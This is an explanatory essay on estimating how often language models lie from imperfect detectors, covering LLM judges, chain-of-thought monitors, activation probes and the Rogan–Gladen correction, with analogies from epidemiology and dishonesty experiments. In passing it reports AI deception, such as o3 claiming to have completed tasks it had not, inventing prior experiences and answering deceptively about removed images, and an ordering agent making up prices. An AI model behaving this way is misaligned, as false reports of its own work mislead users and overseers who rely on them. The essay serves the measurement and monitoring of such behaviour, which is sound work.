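# Estimating how common lying is from an imperfect lie detector

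## Why is the share of flagged answers not the share of lies?

A lie detector for a language model checks each answer the model has given and flags those it classifies as lies. Developers and outside researchers run such detectors on large collections of answers to learn how often a model lies to its users. They want to know the prevalence, which is the true share of lies among those answers, but the detector gives them the flag rate, which is the share of answers it flags. The two usually differ because detectors miss some lies and flag some honest answers, and the number of missed lies rarely equals the number of honest answers flagged.

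Medicine has long had the same problem. A blood test can miss some infections and flag some uninfected people, so the share of people who test positive, which epidemiologists call the apparent prevalence, usually differs from the share who are infected. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, concluded that the apparent prevalence in many published medical studies is biased and cannot be interpreted correctly without a correction. The share of flagged answers has the same defect, and it is also harder to interpret because researchers do not agree on what counts as a lie by a language model.

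### What counts as a lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is stating something you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood has made an error rather than lied, and a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement was true. Checking answers against the facts therefore cannot settle which of them are lies. A chatbot that gives a wrong date because its training data contained that date has made an error, but one that reports a successful test run when its own reasoning records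 that it never ran the tests is a much better candidate for a lie.

Belief and intention are both hard to establish in a language model, and researchers have relaxed the definition of lying in different ways. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, but note that everyday usage normally also requires an intent to deceive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) keep the intent requirement. They study strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, and distinguish it from mistakes and from known falsehoods without deceptive intent. For example, they doubt that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is trying to make Alice believe anything,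 because it may only be acting on a trained reflex.

Whether role-play counts as lying depends on the definition. Suppose a user asks a model to play a conspiracy theorist, and the model asserts that the 1969 Moon landing was staged. On the traditional definition, this resembles an actor's line on stage, which is not a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a lie because the paper compares every statement with what the model asserts in its default role as a helpful assistant. The reason for this choice is practical, since the user sees the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role.

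OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the GPT-5 models, uses a working definition under which an answer is deceptive if it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This avoids the question of what the model believes about the world. OpenAI's examples come from an earlier model, o3, which sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it had not completed or made up prior experiences. A grader can look for such cases by comparing the answer with the model's written reasoning and the record of its actions. The definition works only where the written reasoning fairly reflects how the model arrived at its answer. It also includes some conduct that few people would call lying, since one of OpenAI's categories covers answers in which the model decided to leave out citations that its instructions required, often when no relevant citations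 existed.

Under any definition of lying, someone has to judge whether particular answers are lies. An answer's reference label is the judgement that an evaluator treats as the truth about that answer. Prevalence is always the share of answers labelled as lies under some set of reference labels.

### Units and populations

"The model lies 0.5% of the time" is an incomplete statement because it doesn't specify whether the 0.5% is a share of factual claims, answers or conversations. The same behavior gives very different figures for each. Assuming that lies occur independently, if 1% of claims are lies and an answer contains 20 claims, about 18% of answers contain at least one lie. Under the same assumption, if 0.5% of answers contain a lie and a conversation has ten answers, close to 5% of conversations contain at least one lie.

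Comparisons between models also depend on whether claims or answers are counted. In an OpenAI measurement of factual errors rather than deception, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. Part of that gap may reflect severity, since the first figure also includes minor errors.

A rate also describes a specific population, defined by product, users and dates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, is unusually clear about its population. It reports rates per 100,000 final answers, counting the last answer in each conversation as sampled. The conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using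 OpenAI's programming interface, the coding product Codex, Temporary Chats, employees' own use and any conversation with an attached file. For GPT-5.4, the sample covers two weeks in March 2026. A rate from this sample could be accurate and still be a poor guide to what happens in Codex.

The measured rate of deception can depend more on which conversations are sampled than on which model is tested. OpenAI reports that o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time when testers asked it about images they had removed, while a detector flagged about 4.8% of its answers in conversations representative of ordinary use. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its estimates reflect a particular point in time, since both the traffic and the measuring procedures drift. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within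 a single model's deployment than between one model and its successor, although changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this.

### How the detectors work

Researchers use three main kinds of detector on language models. One is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's outputs. The judge may be given only the question and the answer, or the correct answer as well. For example, von Klinski and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether each role-played response clearly contradicted the facts. A judge given only the answer and the facts can recognise a false answer, but it has little evidence about whether the other model believed it.

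A chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that flags deception, has more evidence because it reads the reasoning another model wrote before answering. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the full transcript, including the reasoning, but removed the opening instructions so that the monitor could not simply read an order to lie. It graded its confidence that the other model was lying from 0 to 10, and they counted a grade of 8 or more as a flag. The rules given to a monitor can make it more likely to flag honest answers or more likely to miss lies. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) told their monitor not to flag ordinary errors or cases with insufficient evidence of deception. Such a rule helps keep honest answers from being flagged but lets some lies through.

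An activation probe is a small classifier that estimates how likely a lie is from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text, so it works without the written reasoning. Researchers train a probe on contrasting examples, such as text the model processed when instructed to be honest and similar text it processed when instructed to deceive. One of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested scores an answer by averaging over its tokens (words or pieces of words) and flags the answer if the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a collection of ordinary answers. A lower threshold would catch more lies but also flag more honest answers. Every detector that produces a score has this trade-off, so its error rates depend partly on the threshold people choose.

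### A million answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are lies. A detector flags 80% of the lies and 1% of the honest answers. These numbers are invented, though the probe's threshold above is also meant to flag 1% of honest answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lies | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest answers | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
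| Total | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's sensitivity (also called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of lies that it flags, here 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of honest answers that it leaves unflagged, here 985,050 out of 995,000, or 99%. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 1%. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so none of them changes just because lies become more or less common.

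Precision is the share of flagged answers that are lies, and it is calculated from counts in both rows. Here it is 4,000 out of 13,950, or about 29%. Medical and veterinary researchers call this the positive predictive value. *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, a study of disease surveillance in livestock, defines it as depending on prevalence as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. In this example, about seven in ten flags fall on honest answers even though the specificity is 99%.

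The flag rate is 13,950 out of 1,000,000, or 1.395%, nearly three times the true 0.5%. The reason is the size of the two groups. There are 199 honest answers for every lie, and 1% of a very large group outnumbers 80% of a very small one. In general:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, the share of flagged answers is 0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 0.01395. If the model never lied, the first term would be zero and the detector would still flag 1% of its answers.

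When lies are rare, specificity therefore affects the number of flags far more than sensitivity does. Raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would add 1,000 flags to the table, while lowering the specificity from 99% to 98% would add 9,950. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a study of tuberculosis testing, contains a similar calculation, in which losing ten percentage points of specificity produces 80 more false positives per thousand people when 20% have the condition, but only 20 more when 80% have it.

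### When the flag rate is too low

The flag rate can also be lower than the share of lies. If 10% of the million answers are lies, the same detector flags 80,000 of the 100,000 lies and 9,000 of the 900,000 honest answers. The flag rate is then 8.9%, because the 20,000 missed lies outnumber the 9,000 false alarms.

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 1.40% | 29% |
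| 2% | 2.58% | 62% |
| 4.76% | 4.76% | 80% |
| 10% | 8.90% | 90% |
| 20% | 16.80% | 95% |

Somewhere between the two cases the errors cancel. This happens when the number of missed lies equals the number of honest answers flagged:

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The share of flagged answers equals the share of lies when the prevalence is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which here is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.76%. The detector then misses about 9,524 lies and flags about 9,524 honest answers. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) includes the same formula and the observation that, for given error rates, a plain count of flags is unbiased only at this prevalence. The count is too high when the prevalence is lower and too low when it is higher.

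*Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* shows the same pattern in a simulation of a test that looks for many subtypes of a disease at once. The sensitivity was again 80% and the specificity was 99.75%, which puts the crossing point at about 1.2%. Most subtypes were rarer than that, so the test overstated their prevalence, while it understated the prevalence of the most common ones. Without knowing something about a lie detector's error rates, an evaluator cannot tell whether its flag rate overstates or understates the share of lies.

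### Judging an answer and estimating a share

With a precision of 29%, the detector in the example would be a poor basis for acting on any single answer, since a flagged answer is more likely to be honest than not. It may still be useful for estimating how common lies are. Machine-learning researchers treat estimating class shares as a separate task, called quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a data challenge in this field, explains that the goal in many applications is to learn how common each class is, and the class of any individual item is of no interest.

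Classifying answers well means making few errors in total, so false positives and missed lies add up. They offset each other when the aim is to estimate a share, and the error in the estimate depends on the difference between them, as *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) points out. In the million-answer example, the sum is 10,950 and the difference is 8,950. A detector that never flagged anything would make only 5,000 errors, and so classify more accurately, but its flag rate would be zero however much the model lied. Conversely, *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) includes a worked case in which a classifier mislabels individual items but still arrives at the correct total of 1,000 positives. The errors cancel out only because of the particular mix of items, and the same classifier would miscount if the mix were different.

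A more dependable way to use a weak detector is to correct for its errors, by subtracting the expected false flags and scaling up for the lies it misses. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of only 60% and a specificity of 90%. If 0.5% of the million answers are lies, it flags 102,500 answers, and only 3% of those flags are correct, which is too few to judge any single answer by. If 1% are lies, it flags 105,000. The difference of 2,500 flags is about eight times the typical chance variation of around 300, so an evaluator who knew the error rates exactly could easily tell the two cases apart. But a small error in those rates could hide the difference. If the false positive rate were 10.25% instead of 10%, the model that lies in 0.5% of its answers would also produce about 105,000 flags.

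## How is the flag rate corrected when the detector's error rates are known?

An evaluator who has counted the flags and knows the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate has only one unknown left, the prevalence. The equation for the flag rate can therefore be solved for it:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Multiplying out the second term gives:

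flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + false positive rate − prevalence × false positive rate

Two of these terms contain the prevalence. Grouping them gives:

flag rate = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The difference in brackets is Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. Textbooks usually write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which comes to the same thing. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J leaves the prevalence on its own:

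prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / J

This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the million-answer example, the detector flags 80% of lies and 1% of honest answers, so J is 0.79. The flag rate is 1.395%, so the formula gives (0.01395 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.005, which matches the true lying rate of 0.5%.

The calculation can also be done in counts. If all million answers were honest, the detector would flag 10,000. It flagged 13,950, so lies must account for the extra 3,950. Replacing an honest answer with a lie adds 0.79 flags on average, because the detector flags a lie with probability 0.80 and an honest answer with probability 0.01. The number of lies is therefore 3,950 / 0.79 = 5,000.

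The correction can raise a figure as well as lower it. When 10% of the answers were lies, the same detector flagged 8.9% of all answers, and (0.089 − 0.01) / 0.79 gives 10%.

### Origins and a medical example

The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, who showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. The algebra is older. Warner had used an equivalent formula for surveys on sensitive subjects in *Randomized Response* (1965), and Gart and Buck had set out a probabilistic model for comparing diagnostic tests in *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966). Gastwirth later applied the screening model to polygraph data in *The Statistical Precision of Medical Screening Procedures* (1987). Machine-learning researchers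 call the same correction adjusted classify and count.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, uses an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and cleared 96.9% of uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031) / 0.910, or 2.4%, less than half the uncorrected figure. At a false positive rate of 3.1%, about seven of the 12 positive results would be false alarms.

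### How precise the corrected figure is

When the error rates are known exactly, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many random samples equals the true rate of lying. It is unbiased because the sample flag rate equals the population flag rate on average, and the formula only subtracts one constant from the sample flag rate and divides by another.

Any single sample will still be off by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that error. Subtracting a constant doesn't change it, but dividing by J makes it larger:

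standard error = √(flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of answers) / J

Suppose an evaluator runs the detector on 10,000 answers instead of a million. The expected number of flags is about 140, give or take 12, so the flag rate has a standard error of 0.117 percentage points. Dividing by 0.79 gives a standard error of 0.148 points for the corrected rate. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.5% has an interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.8%.

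With a perfect detector, the standard error would be 0.071 points, less than half that of the imperfect detector. In this example, 10,000 answers checked by the imperfect detector give as precise an estimate of the prevalence as about 2,250 answers with perfect labels. A weaker detector increases the standard error far more. The table gives the standard error in percentage points when 0.5% of answers are lies.

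| Number of answers | Perfect detector | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The weakest detector in the table needs about 167,000 answers to match the precision the middle one reaches with 10,000. Extra answers make up for a weak detector only if its error rates are known exactly, because estimated error rates add uncertainty that more answers cannot remove.

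The standard error formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If a sample contains many answers from the same conversations, and the detector tends to make the same mistake throughout a conversation, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Detectors no better than chance

The estimator is undefined when J is zero, because the formula divides by zero. A detector that flags 30% of both lies and honest answers has a flag rate of 30% however common lies are, so its flags provide no information about prevalence. When J is only slightly above zero, the formula gives an estimate, but the standard error is so large that the estimate is of little use.

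According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure deserves to be called a test only if it detects disease better than chance, meaning that J is positive. A flag then raises the probability that a statement is a lie. But Edwards and colleagues show in their supplement that the estimator also recovers the true prevalence when J is negative. It can do so because the detector is consistently wrong in a known direction. Suppose a detector flags only 20% of lies but 40% of honest answers, so that J is −0.2. If its flag rate is 39%, the formula gives (0.39 − 0.40) / −0.2, or 5%.

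### Negative estimates

For a detector with positive J, the expected flag rate ranges from the false positive rate, when no answers are lies, to the sensitivity, when all of them are. An observed flag rate outside that range gives an impossible estimate of prevalence, negative if the rate is below the range and over 100% if it is above.

Sometimes a negative estimate is due only to chance. If 0.5% of a model's answers are lies and an evaluator checks 1,000 of them with the 80%/99% detector, it will flag 14 on average. About 11% of such samples will have nine or fewer flags, which gives a negative estimate.

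A negative estimate can still be informative. Suppose the detector flags 90 out of 10,000 answers, when we would expect 100 false alarms even if the model never lied. The corrected lying rate is −0.13%, with a 95% interval from −0.36% to 0.11%. The true rate can't be negative, but the upper end of the interval suggests that the model lies in fewer than about one in 900 answers.

If the detector flagged only 60 of the 10,000 answers, the false positive rate on these answers would probably be below the assumed 1%, since chance alone would produce so low a count less than once in 10,000 samples. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, likewise treats estimates below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. Edwards and colleagues suggest using this as a check when researchers have to try a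 range of plausible error rates. For instance, if 30% of people test positive and the specificity is above 70%, the sensitivity must be at least 30%, so they would drop any combination with a lower sensitivity.

Many researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, a step called truncation. This brings each negative estimate closer to the true prevalence, which cannot be below zero, but it also biases the estimator upwards. Suppose a model never lies and an evaluator checks 10,000 of its answers every week with the 80%/99% detector. About half of the weekly estimates fall below zero and half above, and their average is zero. If the evaluator raises the negative estimates to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged, the average rises to 0.05%.

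The bias grows as the detector gets weaker. With the 60%/90% detector, the truncated estimates average 0.24% for the same honest model and 0.57% for a model that lies in 0.5% of its answers. The estimated difference between the two models is therefore about 0.33 percentage points, when the true difference is 0.5. Evaluators who average estimates or compare models should keep the negative values and truncate only the final reported figure, if at all.

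### A gate that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case in which there were no flags to correct. They studied an agent, built on a language model, that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate failed none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but a human analyst who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the whole project, the defects were mostly service failures, such as losing track of what was in the customer's cart or mishandling a request to confirm the order, rather than lies, though some involved made-up statistics or prices.

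When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is zero minus the false positive rate. The corrected rate is then zero if the gate never raises a false alarm and negative if it does, and neither value reflects the 23 defects.

A count of zero flags can limit the true rate when the detector's sensitivity is known. If a detector catches 80% of lies and flags none of 100 answers, the prevalence is probably below about 4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate which flags nothing cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent human data, which is right if the gate's sensitivity is unknown. The problem with this gate was that its sensitivity to the defects was close to zero, which made J close to zero as well.

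The judge had picked up many of the problems. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. But the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes caused a failure. Counting the notes would have given a flag rate of 57%, but correcting that rate would have required first measuring how often the notes were right.

When an insensitive gate flags something, the correction is large and depends heavily on the specificity. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate caught 20% of defects and had a flag rate of 10%, the prevalence would be 50% with a specificity of 100%, but 33% with a specificity of 95%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they had not measured the specificity and their sensitivity figure is based on recurring patterns of defects rather than individual conversations.

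### Coin tosses with a known error rate

Few evaluators of language models know their detector's error rates exactly. Economists who study human dishonesty can know one of their error rates in advance by building an experiment around a coin or a die.

Suppose 100 people each toss a coin in private and win a prize if they report heads. Nobody else sees the coins, so no single report of heads proves that someone lied. But if everyone were honest, about 50 people would report heads, so if 60 do, some of them probably lied.

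The Rogan–Gladen estimator shows how many. Treat each reported win as a flag on the person who made it. If everyone who is willing to lie reports a win whatever the coin shows, the sensitivity is 1. An honest person reports a win half the time, so the specificity is 0.5, and J is also 0.5. The formula becomes:

share of liars = (reported wins − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × (reported wins) − 1

With 60% reported wins, an estimated 20% of people are willing liars, meaning they would lie if they lost. About half of them really did toss heads and had no need to lie, so only around 10% of the reports are lies. In a group of 100, about 20 of the 60 people who reported a win are willing liars, and there is no way to tell from the data which ones they are.

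If an honest person wins the prize with some other probability p, the same steps give (reported win rate − p) / (1 − p).

### The die-roll experiment

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced a widely used version of this design with a die. They asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first number they rolled. A roll of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The instructions encouraged participants to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so that even someone looking at the die afterwards could not tell what the first roll had been. Honest reports would put about 16.7% of participants at each payoff. The 389 people taking part for the first time reported the following:

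| Reported payoff (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that at most 22% of participants were full liars, who would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again. A full liar always reports 5 francs, and an honest person does so one time in six, so the estimate is (0.350 − 0.167) / 0.833. It is a maximum because some of the extra reports of 5 may come from people who lie only sometimes.

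They estimated the share of honest participants from the reports of a zero payoff. If nobody lies to receive nothing, the 6.4% who reported zero were all telling the truth. Honest people roll a 6, which pays zero, one time in six, so they should make up six times that share, or about 39% of participants. This estimate is much less precise than the one for full liars because it multiplies a small share by six. Its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 53%, compared with about 16% to 28% for full liars.

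The two estimates leave a large group who were neither fully honest nor full liars. Far more people reported 4 francs than honest reporting could explain, so some participants lied but claimed less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that these participants wanted to disguise their lies. A formula that divides people into liars and honest people cannot describe this group.

The estimates also changed with experience. Among 111 people who took part twice, the estimated share of honest participants was 27% the second time, and the share of full liars was at most 42%.

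### Larger samples and smaller ones

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put all the reports on a common scale from −1, the lowest possible payoff, to 1, the highest, with 0 as the average payoff if everyone reported honestly. In a coin-toss study, the average on this scale is 2 × (share of tosses reported as wins) − 1. Across all the studies it was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of the money they could have gained by lying.

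Abeler and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, these experiments show how much money people passed up but not how many of them lied. In a die-roll study, the average can be the same whether a few people claim the maximum or many exaggerate slightly. The 23% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of people who lied.

The simple formula can also mislead in small experiments, because the number of real wins may be far from what the odds suggest. If two people out of four report heads, the formula estimates that there are no liars, but perhaps only one coin landed heads and one person lied. *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution* (Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval, 2018) instead averages over every possible number of real wins, from zero up to the number reported. For each number, the method calculates what share of the losers must have lied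 and weights it by how likely that number of wins is for a fair coin. With two reported heads out of four, it gives 16.7% instead of zero. With 60 out of 100, it gives 19.6% (95% interval 4.4% to 33.7%), close to the simple formula's 20%.

That interval is too narrow. In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) tested the method on simulated experiments in which he had set the probability of lying, and found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 71% of the time. One reason is that the method ignores that a large number of reported heads is evidence that many of the coins landed heads, as well as evidence of lying. If ten people out of ten report heads, it estimates that 100% are liars, with no uncertainty, although ten honest people would produce the same result about once in 1,024 tries.

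Conventional intervals based on the simple formula did much better in the same simulations, containing the true value 94.4% of the time. For 60 wins out of 100, the standard error given earlier gives an interval of about 1% to 39%. Hugh-Jones recommends conventional intervals for experiments with at least 100 participants. For smaller experiments, he prefers a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every probability of lying from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and then updates on the reports.

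His simulations also show that the conventional estimate is biased upward in small samples. It was too high by an average of 3.5 percentage points with 10 participants and 0.25 points with 500. This bias probably comes from setting negative estimates to zero, since the formula is unbiased before that step.

Even 100 participants are too few to reliably detect a small share of liars. Using the Bayesian method, Hugh-Jones found that an experiment of that size has about an 81% chance of detecting lying when 25% of people would lie, but only a 21% chance when 10% would.

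### What these experiments assume

In a coin-toss experiment, the coin determines the specificity, so researchers can check it by tossing the coin many times. The sensitivity of 1 depends on the assumption that anyone willing to lie always does so after losing. If some people lie after only some of their losses, 2 × (reported wins) − 1 still estimates the average probability that a participant lies after losing, but no longer estimates the share of people who are liars.

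The formula also assumes that nobody who wins reports a loss, and there is good evidence for this. Garbarino and colleagues cite an experiment in which a die secretly sent each roll to the experimenters by Bluetooth. Participants under-reported only 9 of 2,880 rolls.

Another assumption is that participants believe nobody can catch them. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi tested this by having 137 people take their winnings in coins from an envelope and drop the sealed remainder into a box, so that nobody could connect a report with a person. The results did not differ significantly from those of a comparison group whose reports the experimenters could trace. Whether anyone can see the roll itself does seem to matter. When Abeler and colleagues ran the random draw on a computer that recorded the outcome, participants exaggerated significantly less.

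The choice of random device can also change how many people lie. Abeler and colleagues had participants draw from an urn and varied the chance of a high-paying draw. Raising that chance from 10% to 60% increased the share of people who lied to get the higher payment by almost 30 percentage points. Researchers who know the odds can correct for honest wins, but the corrected figure applies only to people facing those odds. A coin toss and a die roll can therefore give different shares of liars even when both estimates are accurate.

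### Randomised response

Warner's 1965 method uses chance for a different purpose, to let people tell the truth about something embarrassing. A random device, hidden from the interviewer, decides which question each person answers. In an example from Wikipedia's *Randomized response*, people secretly throw a die. Those who throw a 6 say whether it is true that they have used marijuana, and everyone else says whether it is true that they have never used it. The interviewer therefore cannot tell whether a "yes" came from a user or a non-user.

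The interviewer can still estimate the share of users. A user says "yes" one time in six and a non-user five times in six, so J is 1/6 − 5/6, or −2/3. If 75 out of 100 people say "yes", the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (0.75 − 0.833) / −0.667, or 12.5%. The correction works even though a "yes" makes it less likely that someone is a user.

This privacy increases the standard error to about 6.5 percentage points in this example, compared with 3.3 points if all 100 people had answered a direct question truthfully. The randomised survey would need almost four times as many people to be equally precise.

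Researchers have since used simpler versions. DRZE's *Randomized response*, an explanation from a German reference centre for bioethics, describes a doping survey in which people whose mothers were born between January and April had to answer "yes" whatever the truth. The researchers didn't know the mothers' birthdays, but they knew what share of births falls in those months. The sensitivity is 1, and if that share is a third, the false positive rate is one third. If 40% of respondents answered "yes", about 10% would have used banned substances.

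All these surveys rely on people following the instructions. In the doping survey, some people who have never used banned substances may refuse to say "yes" even when the rules require it, for fear of looking guilty. The false positive rate would then be lower than the share of births used to estimate it, and the formula would subtract too much. If a tenth of the innocent people told to say "yes" said "no" instead, the actual false positive rate would be 30%. With 10% of respondents doping, 37% would answer "yes", and the formula would give an estimate of about 5.5%.

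## Can a share be estimated better than by classifying and counting?

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same correction while working on a different problem. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many news articles about terrorism appear each month. The obvious approach, called classify and count, is to train a classifier, run it on the month's articles and count the ones it labels positive. Forman (2005) introduced quantification for problems of this kind in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*.

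Forman's adjusted count, now usually called adjusted classify and count, is the Rogan–Gladen estimator multiplied by the number of articles. Forman's paper cites none of the earlier medical work. Other machine-learning researchers rediscovered the formula in 2018 and named it Black-Box Shift Estimation, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025).

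Forman tested the method on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Classify and count was right only near one mix of positives and negatives, and more training data did not fix this. With 200 positive training examples, the adjusted count did about as well as the best method in the study, which was off by about two percentage points on average.

### Label shift

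The correction takes error rates measured on one set of answers, the validation set, and applies them to another. This is justified if the two sets differ only in how common lies are, a condition called label shift. Write X for everything the detector sees of an answer and Y for whether the answer is a lie. Label shift then means:

P(X | Y) is the same in the validation set and the new answers, but P(Y) may differ

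In words, the new lies look like the validation lies and the new honest answers look like the validation honest answers, but the proportion of lies can change. Since the detector applies the same rule to both sets, it flags the same share of lies in each and the same share of honest answers. Its sensitivity and false positive rate therefore carry over, but its precision does not, because precision also depends on how common lies are.

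*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* has an example in which a classifier learns to find solar panels in images of one city and then runs on images of other cities, where panels may be more or less common. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, notes that the assumption of prior probability shift suits cases where the class causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms, and that nobody can infer the new prevalence without some assumption linking the two datasets. The correction needs only a weaker condition, that the detector's scores for each class keep the same distribution, as Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025) explain in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*.

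### Choosing a threshold

A flag records only whether a score is above the threshold, but how high or low the score is can also help estimate prevalence. For example, an invented detector gives each answer a low, medium or high score. In the table, 10% of the new answers are lies, though the evaluator doesn't know this.

| Score | Validation lies | Validation honest answers | New answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
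| Low | 10% | 80% | 73.0% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 16.5% |
| High | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |

Flagging only high scores gives a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, so Youden's J is 0.55. Flagging medium scores as well raises the sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 20%, so J rises to 0.70. Both thresholds give the correct share of 10% here, since (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.55 and (0.27 − 0.20) / 0.70 both equal 0.10. But the estimate varies less by chance with the strict threshold. With 10,000 new answers, its standard error is 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for the loose one.

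*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) describes several rules for choosing the threshold, all due to Forman. One picks the threshold with the largest J, which keeps the formula from dividing by a small number. Another picks the threshold where the false positive rate equals the share of lies missed, and a third picks the one where the sensitivity is about 50%. In the example, the first rule would choose the loose threshold, even though the strict one gives a more precise estimate. The standard error depends on the flag rate as well as J, and the loose threshold flags far more honest answers.

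Median sweep avoids choosing a single threshold by calculating the corrected prevalence at every threshold where J is above 0.25 and taking the median. If the measured error rates are badly off at a few thresholds, the median barely changes. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* replaces the measured error rates with smooth curves and the median with a mean. These changes made it possible to derive the method's bias and variance, and to calculate a cut-off for J instead of using 0.25 as a rule of thumb. Continuous sweep generally beat median sweep in the paper's simulations.

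### Averaging the scores

An evaluator can also skip the threshold and average the scores. The scores must be calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a score of 70% are lies. If half of the validation answers in the example are lies, a low score corresponds to a probability of 10 / (10 + 80), or 11%. A medium score corresponds to 67% and a high score to 92%.

The average over the new answers is 0.73 × 11% + 0.165 × 67% + 0.105 × 92%, or 28.8%, nearly three times the true prevalence. The scores are wrong for the new answers because they are based on half of all answers being lies. For this reason, Forman called this approach, usually known as probabilistic classify and count, ill-conceived.

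The same kind of correction repairs it. On the validation set, lies have an average score of 76.5% and honest answers 23.5%. These averages take the place of the sensitivity and the false positive rate:

prevalence = (0.288 − 0.235) / (0.765 − 0.235) = 10%

This adjusted version doesn't need calibrated scores, since any consistent distortion also affects the validation averages. But it does need graded scores, such as those from an activation probe or a monitor that rates its confidence from 0 to 10. With an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, the evaluator is limited to adjusted classify and count.

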